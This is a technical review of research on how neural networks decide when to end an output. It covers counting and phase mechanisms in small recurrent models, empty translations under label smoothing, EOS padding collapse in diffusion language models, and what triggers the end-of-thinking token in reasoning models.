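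Because the network is linear, the difference that the instruction makes to the state evolves in the same way whatever sequence the network has stored. In plane $q$, after $u$ steps, that difference contributes

$$c_q(u)=\rho_q^u\,b_q\cos(\phi_q+u\omega_q)$$

to the gap between the EOS logit and another token's logit. The angle $\omega_q$ is the turn per step, and $\rho_q$ is the rescaling. The starting angle $\phi_q$ and the size $b_q$ depend on the instruction and on the output weights, which add up the contributions from all the planes.

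Three hands of equal length are enough to show how this can time a stop. Suppose all three point up when the instruction arrives, and that they turn by 45, 90 and 135 degrees per step without shrinking. Each contributes its height:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° hand | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 90° hand | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
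| 135° hand | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | −1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 |

If the rest of the network contributes −2 to the stop margin, the margin becomes positive only at step 8. A different instruction could start the first and third hands pointing down, so that all three point up at step 4 and the output ends there. The time until the stop in this example depends on the angles between the hands, not on a counter that decreases by one at each step.

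In the trained networks, the contributions at EOS were only partly aligned. Dräger's measure of coherence was between 2.6 and 3.6. It would be 8 if all 64 contributions were equal in size and pointed the same way, and around 1 if their directions were random.

To test whether the angles mattered, Dräger took the difference between two runs and rotated its component in each plane by a separate random angle, leaving the lengths unchanged. Across the five networks, the share of outputs that stopped at the right step fell to between 1.5 and 4.7 percent, while at least 99.9 percent of the copied symbols remained correct. The symbols stayed correct partly because of the test's design, since the rotation changed only the difference due to the count and not the rest of the state, which held the sequence.

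Rotating every plane by the same random angle preserved the angles between the hands, but only 27 to 32 percent of outputs stopped correctly. In the three-hand example, turning all the hands by 180 degrees makes them point down together at step 8, for a sum of −3. So the hands have to line up with one another and with the direction that the output weights read. Neither test changed the hands' lengths, which may also matter.

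Dräger could also control the linear network more directly. Starting from a request for three copies, he searched for a single direction that he could add, in different multiples, to the first output state to change the number of copies. He fitted the direction on targets of one, two and five copies. On new sequences, it gave fully correct outputs in 91 to 97 percent of cases across targets of one, two, four and five. It succeeded every time for four copies, which he had left out of the fitting, but failed for six. Random directions of the same size almost never worked.

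### Elapsed position, steps remaining or phase

| Study | Network | What the state tracks | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Translation LSTMs | A count that rises and returns to zero | Activity of individual units |
| Grant and colleagues | GRUs and LSTMs | Responses still to write | Swapping the count between runs |
| Newman and colleagues | LSTMs on brackets | Elapsed position | Training with and without EOS, plots of states |
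| Dräger | Tanh networks | Steps remaining | Shifting the state by one copy |
| Dräger | Linear SSMs | Phases that align at the end | Rotating the phases |

The tasks explain much of the contrast between elapsed position and steps remaining. A network that processes brackets receives no instruction about length, so it can't work out in advance how many steps remain, and position is its best clue to when EOS will come. In the copying task, the instruction fixes the number of steps at the start, and the network couldn't work out when to stop from elapsed position alone.

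Even a successful intervention may not show which quantity a network tracks. In one version of their task, Grant and colleagues used the same token for items and responses. A flexible linear map let them control the trained GRUs through a single countdown, with over 95 percent success. The map worked equally well with two counts, one for items and one for responses. The countdown is the item count minus the response count, so a linear map can convert one description into the other.

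Networks that perform the same task can track timing in different ways, and phase is one of them. The phases in Dräger's SSMs indicated how many steps remained, but a researcher looking for a unit that counts down could miss them. Direct logit attribution at the last step would attribute the output to the planes that line up there, but it wouldn't show that the instruction had set their angles up to 32 steps earlier.

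The size of a network can also change how it stores a sequence. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to repeat a sequence. GRUs with 512 or more units stored the token at each position in its own set of directions, while those with 48 or 64 units reused the same directions at different scales. The smaller GRUs performed the task nearly as well, but swapping directions between runs almost never worked on them.

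### What these experiments can establish

With a small network and an artificial task, researchers know the correct stopping point for every input. They can change the requested length while keeping the content fixed, so any difference between two runs must come from the request. In an ordinary chat, a longer answer usually also has different content. Researchers can also retrain the network with a single change, as Newman and colleagues did by leaving out the EOS token. This gives direct evidence of how training shapes the representation of an ending, which would be very expensive to obtain for a large language model. They can also train several copies and check whether each learns the same solution.

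Dräger knew all the weights and could therefore write exact equations for how an instruction affects later steps. Such equations are much more useful when the state alone links one step to the next. This is not true of transformers, because attention lets each new position read information from all the earlier ones.

Grant and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on their counting task and replaced the whole first-layer state at the latest position with the state from a different run. In a recurrent network, this would replace all stored information about the count. The transformers still produced their original output in 96.4 percent of trials. They recomputed when to stop at each step from the earlier tokens, sometimes also using the tokens' positions. In a one-layer transformer without position information, each item counted towards continuing and each response towards stopping. Adding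 the attention contribution of extra tokens moved EOS to the predicted step every time.

The networks' structure also helps explain this. To keep a running count, a transformer would have to pass it from one position to the next, and each transfer needs another attention layer, so two layers are too few to carry a count through a long output. A deeper transformer could carry one further, and any transformer can keep a count in the text it writes, for example by numbering a list.

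Transformers can fail to stop correctly on long outputs for reasons specific to their design. When Newman and colleagues trained transformers on SCAN outputs of up to 22 actions, none of the longer test outputs was correct. Imposing the right length raised accuracy to 53 percent, so in this case the stopping decision was a large part of the problem. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, traced the problem mainly to absolute position embeddings, which label each token with its place in the sequence. When they replaced these with relative embeddings, which encode the distance between tokens, a standard transformer trained on outputs of up to 27 actions improved from 30 to 100 percent accuracy on longer outputs, even though it still had to predict EOS. The absolute embeddings had supplied the harmful position information in the input, so the network didn't need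 to learn a counter to obtain it.

Large language models also represent length. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes attention heads that compare the current position with a stored goal. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) uses linear probes to read the remaining length from models' states. A transformer with a readable countdown may not carry it forward the way Dräger's networks do, since it could recompute the countdown at every token.

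## Experiments on why models give probability to empty outputs

Researchers can also study stopping by changing how they train a network and comparing its outputs, without looking inside it. They have done this most thoroughly for the empty output, where EOS is the first token. Much of this work is on machine translation, where an empty output is plainly wrong.

### The most probable translation is often empty

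Translation programs usually use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each step and drops the rest, so it can miss the most probable complete translation. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes an exact search that always finds it. Each added token lowers a translation's probability, so the search can abandon any partial translation that is less probable than the best complete one found so far.

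When exact search was run on 2,169 sentences with an English-to-German transformer, the most probable translation was empty for 51.8 percent of them. Greedy decoding and beam search with a beam size of ten never returned an empty translation, although beam search missed the most probable output for 57.7 percent of sentences. Missing it improved the translations overall, as the BLEU score was 30.3 with beam search and 2.1 with exact search.

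The problem occurred across architectures. The rate of empty translations was 47.7 percent for a recurrent network, 41.2 percent for a convolutional one and 25.8 percent for a larger transformer. The rate rose with the length of the source, and for almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was empty. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many were still less than half as long as the source, so the empty output is the extreme case of a bias towards short outputs.

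This finding concerns the probability of a whole output, not the stop margin. At the first step, EOS is far less probable than many words. The empty translation can still be more probable than a full one because its probability has only one factor, while a full translation's probability is the product of one factor per token.

### Label smoothing

*Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) examines why training does not stop models from giving high probability to empty translations. The researchers had removed every pair with an empty side from their English-German data, so no translation in that data began with the end-of-sentence token (EOS). They translated 200 sentences in each of four directions with a beam of 512, wide enough to keep the empty translation as a candidate. The empty translation scored highest for 52.5 percent of sentences from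 German to English and 52 percent from English to German, but only 3 percent from Japanese to Chinese and 1 percent from Chinese to Japanese.

One cause was label smoothing, a common technique for preventing overconfidence. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct token towards 1, but smoothing at the usual strength of 0.1 pushes it towards 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 over the rest of the vocabulary. In theory this lowers the log-probability of a correct translation by about 0.105 per token, since $\ln 0.9 \approx -0.105$. The measured drop was 0.10 or 0.11 in all four translation directions.

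Such a small cost matters because it adds up. Shi and colleagues give the example of a 20-word translation from German to English, using average log-probabilities:

| | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Per token of a correct translation | −0.40 | −0.51 |
| Correct 20-word translation | −8.0 | −10.2 |
| Empty translation | −8.94 | −9.41 |
| More probable | The correct translation | The empty translation |

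Smoothing made the empty translation slightly less probable, from about 1 in 7,600 to 1 in 12,200, but it reduced the correct translation's probability more, so the empty translation became the more probable of the two. On these averages, the empty translation becomes more probable than a correct one at about 22 words without smoothing and 18 with it, which fits the finding that long sentences are affected most.

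Smoothing is only part of the explanation. When Shi and colleagues trained the German-to-English network without it, 43 percent of the outputs were still empty.

### One EOS token for every length

In the smoothed German-to-English network, EOS was nearly 4,000 times as probable as the least probable first token, even though it never appears first in training. Their log-probabilities were −9.41 and −17.67. Shi and colleagues attribute this to using a single EOS token for all sentences. Every training sentence, whether it ends after 5 words or 50, trains the same output weights for that token, so only the network's internal state can keep its logit low at the first step. When lengths are hard to predict, the network gives some probability to lengths that never occurred, including zero.

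To test this, they added 512 EOS tokens to the vocabulary, one for each length. A five-word translation then had to end with the token for length five, and the decoder accepted that token only after the fifth word. The share of empty German-to-English outputs fell from 52.5 to 2.5 percent. The log-probability of ending immediately fell to −30.7, about the same as that of the least probable word.

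The new set-up also exempted the EOS tokens from label smoothing, so it changed two things. The exemption can hardly account for most of the drop in empty outputs, because removing smoothing altogether had left 43 percent of outputs empty. The length-specific tokens nearly eliminated empty outputs, but a bias towards short outputs remained, with outputs on average only 74 percent as long as the reference translations.

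In a second test, Shi and colleagues varied how predictable target lengths were. They measured this by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely target lengths for a given source length. They lowered the perplexity by removing sentence pairs with unusual target lengths, then trained new networks without label smoothing.

| Training data | Perplexity of target length | Log-probability of the empty output | Empty outputs |
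|---|---|---|---|
| English-German, all pairs | 27.4 | −9.47 | 42.5% |
| English-German, most common 75% of lengths | 12.4 | −11.43 | 20% |
| English-German, most common 50% of lengths | 6.9 | −13.26 | 1% |
| Japanese-Chinese, all pairs | 12.0 | −12.77 | 2% |

More predictable lengths went with fewer empty outputs, as expected. But the second and fourth rows have nearly the same perplexity and very different rates of empty outputs, so something else also differs between the language pairs. Removing sentence pairs with unusual lengths probably also removes many faulty translations that break off early, which could themselves cause empty outputs.

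### Faulty pairs and the many ways to be right

Even a perfectly trained model can give its highest probability to a bad output. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, consider a sentence with 20 equally good translations, in a data set where a share $\epsilon$ of the examples has one of 10 bad outputs instead. Each good translation has probability $(1-\epsilon)/20$ and each bad output has probability $\epsilon/10$, so a bad output becomes the most probable only if $\epsilon$ is above one third. But a scientific abstract might have $2^{100}$ good versions, in which case a share of about $8\times10^{-30}$ is enough. Sampling from that model would almost never produce a bad output.

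Real data contain far more faults than that. Yoshida's doctoral thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2023), which contains an earlier version of this argument, examined Europarl, a widely used collection of translated European Parliament proceedings. In 0.39 percent of its 1.9 million German-English pairs, the German text is paired with an empty English side. That is about 1 in 256, so if translating a sentence involves more than eight equally likely two-way choices of wording, no single translation is as probable as the empty one.

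However, developers filter out empty pairs, as Shi and colleagues did for English-German. Yoshida accepts that a model trained on filtered data is strictly wrong to give empty outputs any probability, but considers the error a natural generalisation from the truncated pairs that remain, such as a German sentence meaning "And the lyrics continue:" with the English translation "And". Someone who had seen many such pairs would not think an empty one very unlikely. Yoshida points out that length-specific EOS tokens would also make this generalisation harder. The drop from 52.5 to 2.5 percent therefore fits both explanations.

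Exact searches by Yoshida and colleagues provide better evidence for the role of wording. In a Chinese-to-English model, the most probable translation was empty for 57.7 percent of sentences, and more often for long ones. The model became less likely to stop at once and give an empty translation as sentences got longer, but the probability of each good translation fell faster. When the researchers searched for the most probable translation of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens, the results were nearly always fluent once the length was sufficient.

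The two accounts explain different parts of the finding. An empty output can be the most likely output with a probability of only 1 in 10,000, because good translations divide the probability among themselves. Truncated pairs and the shared EOS token are possible sources of that small probability.

### Chat models and empty replies

Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the most probable reply to 1,000 instructions in three models with 7 billion parameters. For LLaMA, a pretrained model, the most probable reply was empty for 70.7 percent of instructions. The rate was 16 percent for Alpaca and 7.7 percent for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned on example replies. In the fine-tuned models, the empty replies mostly followed open-ended requests, which have many good answers. For 46 instructions, Alpaca's most probable reply was the word "nooutput" in angle brackets, presumably a placeholder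 learned from its fine-tuning data.

None of this shows what happens when a user tells a chat model to reply with nothing. There seem to be only anecdotes about that, not published measurements. A simple first experiment would compare the log-odds of EOS at the first step with and without the instruction. Replies like "nooutput" would need a separate count because they aren't empty.

### Diffusion models that fill up with EOS

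A diffusion language model starts with a fixed number of masked positions rather than writing from left to right. It predicts a token for each position, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and repeats until no masks remain. The user has to choose the number of positions in advance, and the model fills any it does not need with padding.

In 2025, two of the best-known open models of this kind, LLaDA and Dream, used the EOS token as padding. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Padding*, found that LLaDA's replies got shorter when it had more positions to fill. When asked for a Python function that computes factorials, LLaDA wrote a working one if it had 128 positions, but with 1,024 it wrote "Sure," and filled the rest with EOS tokens.

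Models that write from left to right can use EOS as padding with less risk, because training programs usually leave padding out of the loss and earlier positions cannot attend to later ones. LLaDA and Dream have neither protection. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of padding by fine-tuning the pretrained LLaDA on the same 500,000 examples with different padding tokens. All versions except the first used EOS only once, to mark the real ending, and filled the remaining positions with a repeating cycle of new tokens. The table gives accuracy with 1,024 positions on school-level (GSM8K) and competition-level (MATH) mathematics problems.

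| Padding | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| EOS | 0.9% | 40.2% |
| 1 new token | 21.9% | 15.9% |
| Cycle of 3 | 33.3% | 58.3% |
| Cycle of 7 | 34.3% | 79.6% |
| Cycle of 20 | 36.2% | 76.5% |

With EOS padding, the average reply to a MATH problem was 1.4 tokens long, compared with 286 with a cycle of seven padding tokens. Using a single new padding token did not solve the problem, and made it worse on GSM8K. The model could still predict that token with high confidence at the end of the reply and fill those positions first. A cycle of seven divides that confidence among the tokens, so the model fills in words first. Length-specific EOS tokens in translation similarly replace one very common token with several rarer ones.

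*VoidPadding* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also used one new padding token, but prevented the model from selecting it during generation, so the token's high confidence did no harm. LLaDA then solved 78.6 percent of GSM8K problems with 512 positions filled as a single block, compared with 28.4 percent for the original model.

They also worked out how the collapse spreads. Let $F(m)$ be the share of training replies with at most $m$ tokens. Position $i$ holds an EOS token in training whenever the reply has at most $i-1$ tokens, so before any position is filled, the model gives EOS a probability of about $F(i-1)$ there. Liu and colleagues confirmed this match in a model that they trained with EOS padding. EOS is then the top prediction at every position beyond the median reply length. Once EOS tokens fill all positions from $r$ onwards, the probability at an earlier position becomes

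$$\frac{F(i-1)}{F(r-1)}.$$

Suppose half of the training replies have at most 200 tokens and 30 percent have at most 100. At position 101, EOS starts with a probability of 30 percent. Once EOS tokens fill every position beyond 200, that probability rises to 60 percent, and EOS becomes the top prediction at position 101. Each new EOS token makes EOS more likely at the positions before it. The derivation leaves out the user's prompt and any words already in place, so it describes a general tendency and doesn't predict the length of a particular reply.

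Two interventions support this account. Banning EOS raised LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K from 28.4 to 70.7 percent, so the model could fill a long block with a correct solution, although it often repeated its reasoning and answer because it had no way to stop. In one illustrated example, Liu and colleagues blocked attention to each EOS token as soon as the model placed it. The first EOS tokens still appeared at the end, but they did not spread, and the answer was correct. They conclude that the spread is the main cause of the collapse, which is plausible but rests heavily on that example.

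Generating in smaller blocks limits the problem. In *CD4LM* (2026), 99.8 percent of outputs ended within the first 64 tokens when the model filled all 256 positions as one block. With blocks of 32, banning EOS made almost no difference. The model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* was trained with EOS padding only up to the end of each example's last block, and it sometimes filled a 64-token block with EOS tokens from the end backwards. The benefit of correcting for EOS also varies with the set-up. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a gain of only 2.6 points from setting the confidence of EOS to zero in LLaDA.

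### Surplus EOS positions as working space

EOS tokens can also help a diffusion model. In *Diffusion LLMs can think EoS-by-EoS*, Breckner and Schuster (2026) tested whether models use surplus EOS positions for hidden computation. The tasks were sums, small Sudoku puzzles and questions about which objects were in which box after a series of moves. Giving the models more positions generally improved accuracy, even though the answer already fitted in the shortest length tested and the extra positions mostly held EOS tokens.

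More positions also meant more steps, so Breckner and Schuster next fixed the number of masks and steps and appended 1 to 128 EOS tokens. On Sudoku, going from 1 to 128 raised accuracy by about 10 percent in LLaDA1.5 and 3 percent in Dream. On sums and boxes, four EOS tokens were enough to get close to the best result. LLaDA2.0-mini hardly benefited, and with 128 added EOS tokens it wrote no words. Its training had moved towards small blocks that cannot attend to later blocks, which may be why it could not use the added tokens.

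They then replaced the internal states at 16 EOS positions with those from a run on a different question, such as one about another box. On both sums and boxes, LLaDA1.5 and Dream then gave the other question's answer more often than the original one, though most of Dream's answers to sums matched neither. The researchers report that outputs on Sudoku stayed closer to the original answers, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the intervention worked on Sudoku too.

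The patching shows that the EOS positions carry information that affects the answer. It is weaker evidence that the models reason there. Every position in these models can attend to the whole prompt, so the copied states may have carried over the other question rather than intermediate results. Either way, EOS tokens in a diffusion model may do more than mark the end, and removing them could change the answer as well as its length.

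### Causes in training and causes in the network

Retraining experiments can explain why many models share a tendency. Tracing the components that raise the EOS logit at LLaDA's last positions might show how it predicts padding there, but would not show that a different padding token would have prevented the collapse. Similarly, a circuit in one translation network could not explain why the German-English networks had so many more empty outputs than the Chinese-Japanese ones. Retraining also leads directly to a remedy, since developers control the data, the padding and the loss.

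A cause in training does not explain an individual output. The shared EOS token was the same for all 200 German sentences, yet nearly half did not have an empty output. Average lengths and probabilities can be used to predict which sentences are at risk of an empty output, but they do not show what the network computed for any one sentence. Shi and colleagues expected the counting units found in earlier translation networks to keep the EOS probability low until the translation should end. They did not check whether those units behaved differently when the empty translation scored highest, which would require examining the network's internals.

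Interventions on a trained network can also show how a learned tendency takes effect during a run, as blocking attention did in LLaDA. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) found that Dream's activations contain an estimate of how far the filling-in has progressed. Steering that estimate to its maximum made Dream place EOS tokens early in the run and near the start of the reply, and the output collapsed. The padding explains why one early EOS token leads to more, and the steering identifies an internal signal that can trigger the first.

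## Interventions on how language models end answers and reasoning

Unlike in Dräger's copying task, nobody can specify the correct stopping point for most requests to a large language model. Researchers instead change something inside the model and see whether its output changes in length or ends at a different point.

### Units that affect the length of a summary

Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for length information in models from the Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. They had the models shorten sentences by leaving out the less important words. At each output step, they recorded activations from different parts of each layer, then trained a small network to predict the step number from them. The second layer's attention output usually gave the best predictions. In Llama-2-7B, these predictions accounted for 95 to 99 percent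 of the variation in the step number, depending on the prompt.

This probe predicts how many tokens the model has written, not how many remain. A model needs position information for many purposes besides stopping, so Moon and colleagues also changed the activations. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, they ranked the 5,120 units of the second layer's attention output by how well each alone predicted the step number. The best unit accounted for 11 percent of the variation when the prompt did not mention length, and 38 percent when the prompt gave the number of tokens to keep. They then multiplied the top units by a fixed factor at every output position.

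With the more specific prompt, positive factors shortened the summaries and negative ones lengthened them. In one example, the model normally cut a 22-word sentence about a footballer to 7 words. When the researchers multiplied the top ten units by −10, the summary grew to 19 words and kept a clause about who had told reporters the news. Doing the same to the ten lowest-ranked units left the 7-word summary unchanged.

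With less specific prompts, positive factors did not shorten the summaries. Scaling also had little effect on models with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share part of their computation, unless the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on the task. Of the models they compared, only Llama 2 7B and 13B did not use this design.

The units clearly influence length in Llama-2-13B-Chat, but they may not influence the model's tendency to stop after a given text. The 19-word summary is longer because the model included more content, and the EOS token may have been just as likely after its last word as after the last word of the short version. Comparing the log-odds of EOS after the same text, with and without scaling, would separate an effect on stopping from an effect on content.

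### The end of a list

In an informal exploration of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, a researcher asked for lists of things such as vegetables or countries. Some prompts asked for a short list, some for a long one, and some did not mention length. In the last few items of a list, the model almost always put a blank token, which readers of the output would not see, before the line break. The researcher measured how close the list was to ending by the difference between the logits of the blank token and the line break.

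The researcher then used attribution to find the sparse autoencoder features that contributed most to this difference, and set the top five to zero in one layer at a time. Doing this in the first layer added about 22 items to the average list, making it about as long as when the prompt asked for a long list. Those features mostly responded to the word "short" in the prompt. Removing features from the attention outputs of various layers added only about one to three items.

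The features for "short" are a cause of the early ending, but editing the prompt could also have revealed this. They help set the length of the list, as "four" does in a request for four planets, but the experiment does not show what the model computes after each item. The blank token is also an imperfect sign of the ending, since it sometimes appeared several items before the last.

A longer list can also be a side effect of damage to the model. When the researcher zeroed the outputs of attention heads instead of selected features, the lists again failed to end, but the model kept repeating items.

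### Breaking a line at a fixed width

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku ends a line of text, which is a smaller decision than ending an output but has a clear rule. Some documents, such as old emails, break every line before a fixed width. To continue such a document, a model has to predict the newline token in the right places, although the text never states the width and the model reads tokens instead of characters.

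In the main example, the line width is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum" followed by a full stop. The line has room for 8 more characters, but the word needs 10 with its space and full stop, so the model should break the line.

The model first counts the characters in the line, using attention heads in the first two layers to combine the lengths of the tokens since the last newline. It represents the count, from 1 to 150, as a position along a twisting curve in a six-dimensional part of the residual stream, rather than as a single activation that grows with the count. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinct without requiring very large activations.

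Other heads, called boundary heads, compare this count with the width of earlier lines. Each attends strongly to the previous newline when the count is a certain number of characters below that width. One of these heads responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads tuned to different distances together give a precise estimate of how many remain.

Finally, the model combines the number of characters remaining with the length of the word it is about to write. These two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from average activations. On real text, it ranked a place that needed a newline above one that did not 91 percent of the time.

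Erasing the six-dimensional part of the model's activations that represents the character count made the model much worse at predicting newlines but had little effect on other tokens. Replacing the count with the average activation for a different count changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum". Both interventions also worked on a two-dimensional part that represents the characters remaining.

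The account covers both the line-length limit and the foil, which is the word the model would write if it didn't break the line. With the same 8 characters remaining, the model should break the line before "aluminum" but not before "tin". The most influential feature in the attribution graph for this example raised the probability of a newline and lowered that of "aluminum".

Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching without an attribution graph. They made little progress because they were training probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. An attribution graph later showed them which quantities to look for. This worked partly because the relevant features were active, which is not always true when a model stops.

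It is less clear how far this mechanism extends to the ends of whole outputs, since most answers, unlike lines, have no exact limit. Dunefsky and colleagues found heads that compare the current position with a stored goal, which suggests that models make similar comparisons in other counting tasks. Models also differ in how well they break lines. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which looks for the same representation in open models, reports that size alone does not determine how well a model does this.

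### What triggers the end-of-thinking token

A reasoning model's working usually has no such limit on its length. An informal study posted on a research forum in July 2026 used school-level problems from GSM8K to investigate what makes Qwen3-1.7B write the end-of-thinking token.

To find out when the model had an answer, the study cut off the reasoning at various points, added a cue such as "The final answer is", and let the model complete it. The answer counts as settled at the earliest point from which every forced answer is correct. When the study substituted reasoning from a different problem, accuracy collapsed, so the model was not answering from the question alone.

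The study gives two figures for when the answer settles. According to its summary, most of the problems the model solves are settled about halfway through the reasoning, while in its results the median is around 30 percent. The two are compatible, because if half of the problems have settled by 30 percent, more will have settled by halfway. The median is the better-defined figure, and the study's claim that the remaining 70 percent is largely overthinking depends on it.

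At the step where the model ended its reasoning, the MLP in layer 27 of 28 contributed about 40 percent of the end-of-thinking token's logit. The eight largest contributors, mostly MLPs, accounted for 71 percent. These are shares of the raw logit, and shares of the stop margin could differ. The stop margin stayed far below zero throughout the reasoning, even after the answer had settled, then jumped in a single step when the model wrote a sentence stating its final answer.

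To test whether that sentence triggered the end-of-thinking token, the author copied it into the middle of the reasoning and checked whether the token became the most likely next one.

| Sentence inserted into the reasoning | Traces in which the model would stop |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer, after the answer had settled | 94% |
| The model's own answer, before it had settled | 16% |
| The answer to a different problem | 19% |
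| The same sentence with a different number | 8% |
| A random sentence with no answer | 0% |

The author concludes that the late MLPs check a stated answer against one the model has computed internally. The gap between 94 and 8 percent is strong evidence that the number itself matters, not just the form of the sentence, but it is weaker evidence of an internal check. By the time an answer has settled, the number may already appear in the written reasoning, for instance at the end of a calculation, so the model could be matching the sentence against its own text. A wrong number might also have its effect by making the foil, "Wait", a much more likely next word. Repeating the test on traces where the number has not yet appeared would test the first possibility, and recording the two tokens' logits separately would test the second.

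When the author removed the four most important MLPs at the ends of sentences, the model could not end its reasoning, although its text remained coherent. Copying the internal state from the real stopping point to the end of an earlier sentence made the model stop there in about 99 percent of cases. The best single direction had only about 20 percent of the effect of copying the full state. No direction made the model stop at an ordinary point in the middle of its reasoning, but steering could change whether it stopped just after stating an answer.

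The 99 percent figure is less informative than it looks, because copying the complete state so close to the output would transfer almost any next token. It is mainly useful for comparison with the single direction. The ablation has a similar weakness, because MLPs so near the output may just be turning an earlier decision into a high logit. Attention heads contributed little to the logit directly, but any comparison with earlier text must depend on their indirect effects, which this split of the logit leaves out.

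That steering failed suggests that the decision does not depend on a single quantity that builds up as the model reasons. But steering could also fail because the direction is averaged over many problems and the relevant state differs with each answer. The author found late MLPs with a similar role in Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small-24B, so the pattern is not limited to one small model.

A similar jump occurs in a model that reasons by passing vectors from one step to the next instead of writing words. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) ends this reasoning once a vector points in nearly the same direction as the embedding of the end-of-thinking token. In preliminary checks, the similarity typically stayed below 0.2 (1 means the same direction) until it rose sharply near the final answer.

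### How close the model comes to stopping earlier

The end-of-thinking token can rank high among the possible next tokens well before the model selects it. Liu and Wang (2025) observed in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* that it is often among the ten most likely tokens at the end of a sentence, but that the model tends to choose words such as "wait" or "but" instead.

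This is consistent with a stop margin far below zero, because the tenth most likely token can still be very unlikely. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) examined 492 places where models wrote "wait", in the 100 responses that used the word most, and found that its average probability was 0.88. If the end-of-thinking token had a probability of 0.001 at such a place, it could easily rank in the top ten, yet the stop margin would be about −6.8.

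*ThinkBrake* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compares the end-of-thinking token with the most likely other token at the end of each sentence, and ends the reasoning if the other token's log-probability is higher by no more than a set threshold. This difference is the stop margin with its sign reversed, divided by the temperature. For four Qwen3 models the threshold was 0.1, so the other token could be at most about 11 percent more likely. The method cut these models' thinking tokens by 8 to 27 percent on mathematics and science problems. The margin must therefore often have come close to zero before the model would have stopped by itself.

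Average accuracy hardly changed in three of these models. In the fourth, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it fell from 83.7 to 79.7 percent, mainly because of problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. On the 2024 AIME problems, accuracy fell from 77.1 to 67.2 percent. The remaining reasoning may therefore still be useful when stopping and continuing are nearly tied.

In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue that models know when to stop but that ordinary sampling hides it. Their search keeps several partial lines of reasoning at once and ranks each by the average log-probability of all its tokens. They tested it with a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 competition math problems from the MATH-500 set.

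| Method | Accuracy | Average thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 84% | 3,126 |
| Search, ranking by the newest token only | 79% | 1,712 |
| Search, ranking by the average over all tokens | 92% | 2,213 |

In the search that ranked candidates by the average, the end-of-thinking token tended to rank first whenever it appeared. Its probability as the next token could be fairly low, so sampling would often miss that ending.

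These results show that the model can produce short, correct reasoning and gives it a high probability per token. They are weaker evidence that a model partway through a long line of reasoning has a signal that it could stop, because the search changes the reasoning as well as where it ends. A fairer test would keep the reasoning fixed and change only its endpoint.

### How much reasoning follows the settled answer

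Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, held the model's reasoning fixed. After each sentence of the reasoning, they inserted the end-of-thinking token and the start of an answer, and recorded the model's answer. Across their tasks and models, about half of the reasoning tokens came after the answer last changed. On three harder benchmarks, the share was 32 to 67 percent.

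For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32 percent of cases, but this average combines very different tasks. The answer changed in about 2 percent of cases when the task was to choose a software tool, and in about 81 percent of mathematics problems with numerical answers, where it changed seven times on average. After many of those changes, the model returned to its earlier answer within a few sentences. When the answer never changed, the model would have given the same answer without any reasoning, so the reasoning can hardly have determined it.

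Liu and Wang used a similar method with a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on the larger model's reasoning. Its answers typically settled almost at once for simple factual questions, but most often around 80 percent of the way through the reasoning for GSM8K, much later than the 30 percent median in Qwen3-1.7B. One likely reason is that the distilled model used only 236 tokens on an average GSM8K problem, so little of its reasoning could be surplus. Liu and Wang also required only that a settled answer stay the same, while the Qwen3-1.7B study required it to be correct. The amount of surplus reasoning therefore depends heavily on the model as well as the task.

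All these figures rely on hindsight, because only someone who has seen the complete reasoning can tell which change of answer was the last. Song and colleagues also relied on hindsight when they forced Qwen3-4B-Thinking to answer at the end of every sentence and then picked the best stopping point for each problem. This raised average accuracy by 8 percent and cut thinking tokens by 72 percent, but they used the correct answers to pick the points, so a lucky early guess counted as a success. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) uses such idealised choices as a reference to measure how far a practical method falls short of the best possible trade-off between tokens and accuracy.

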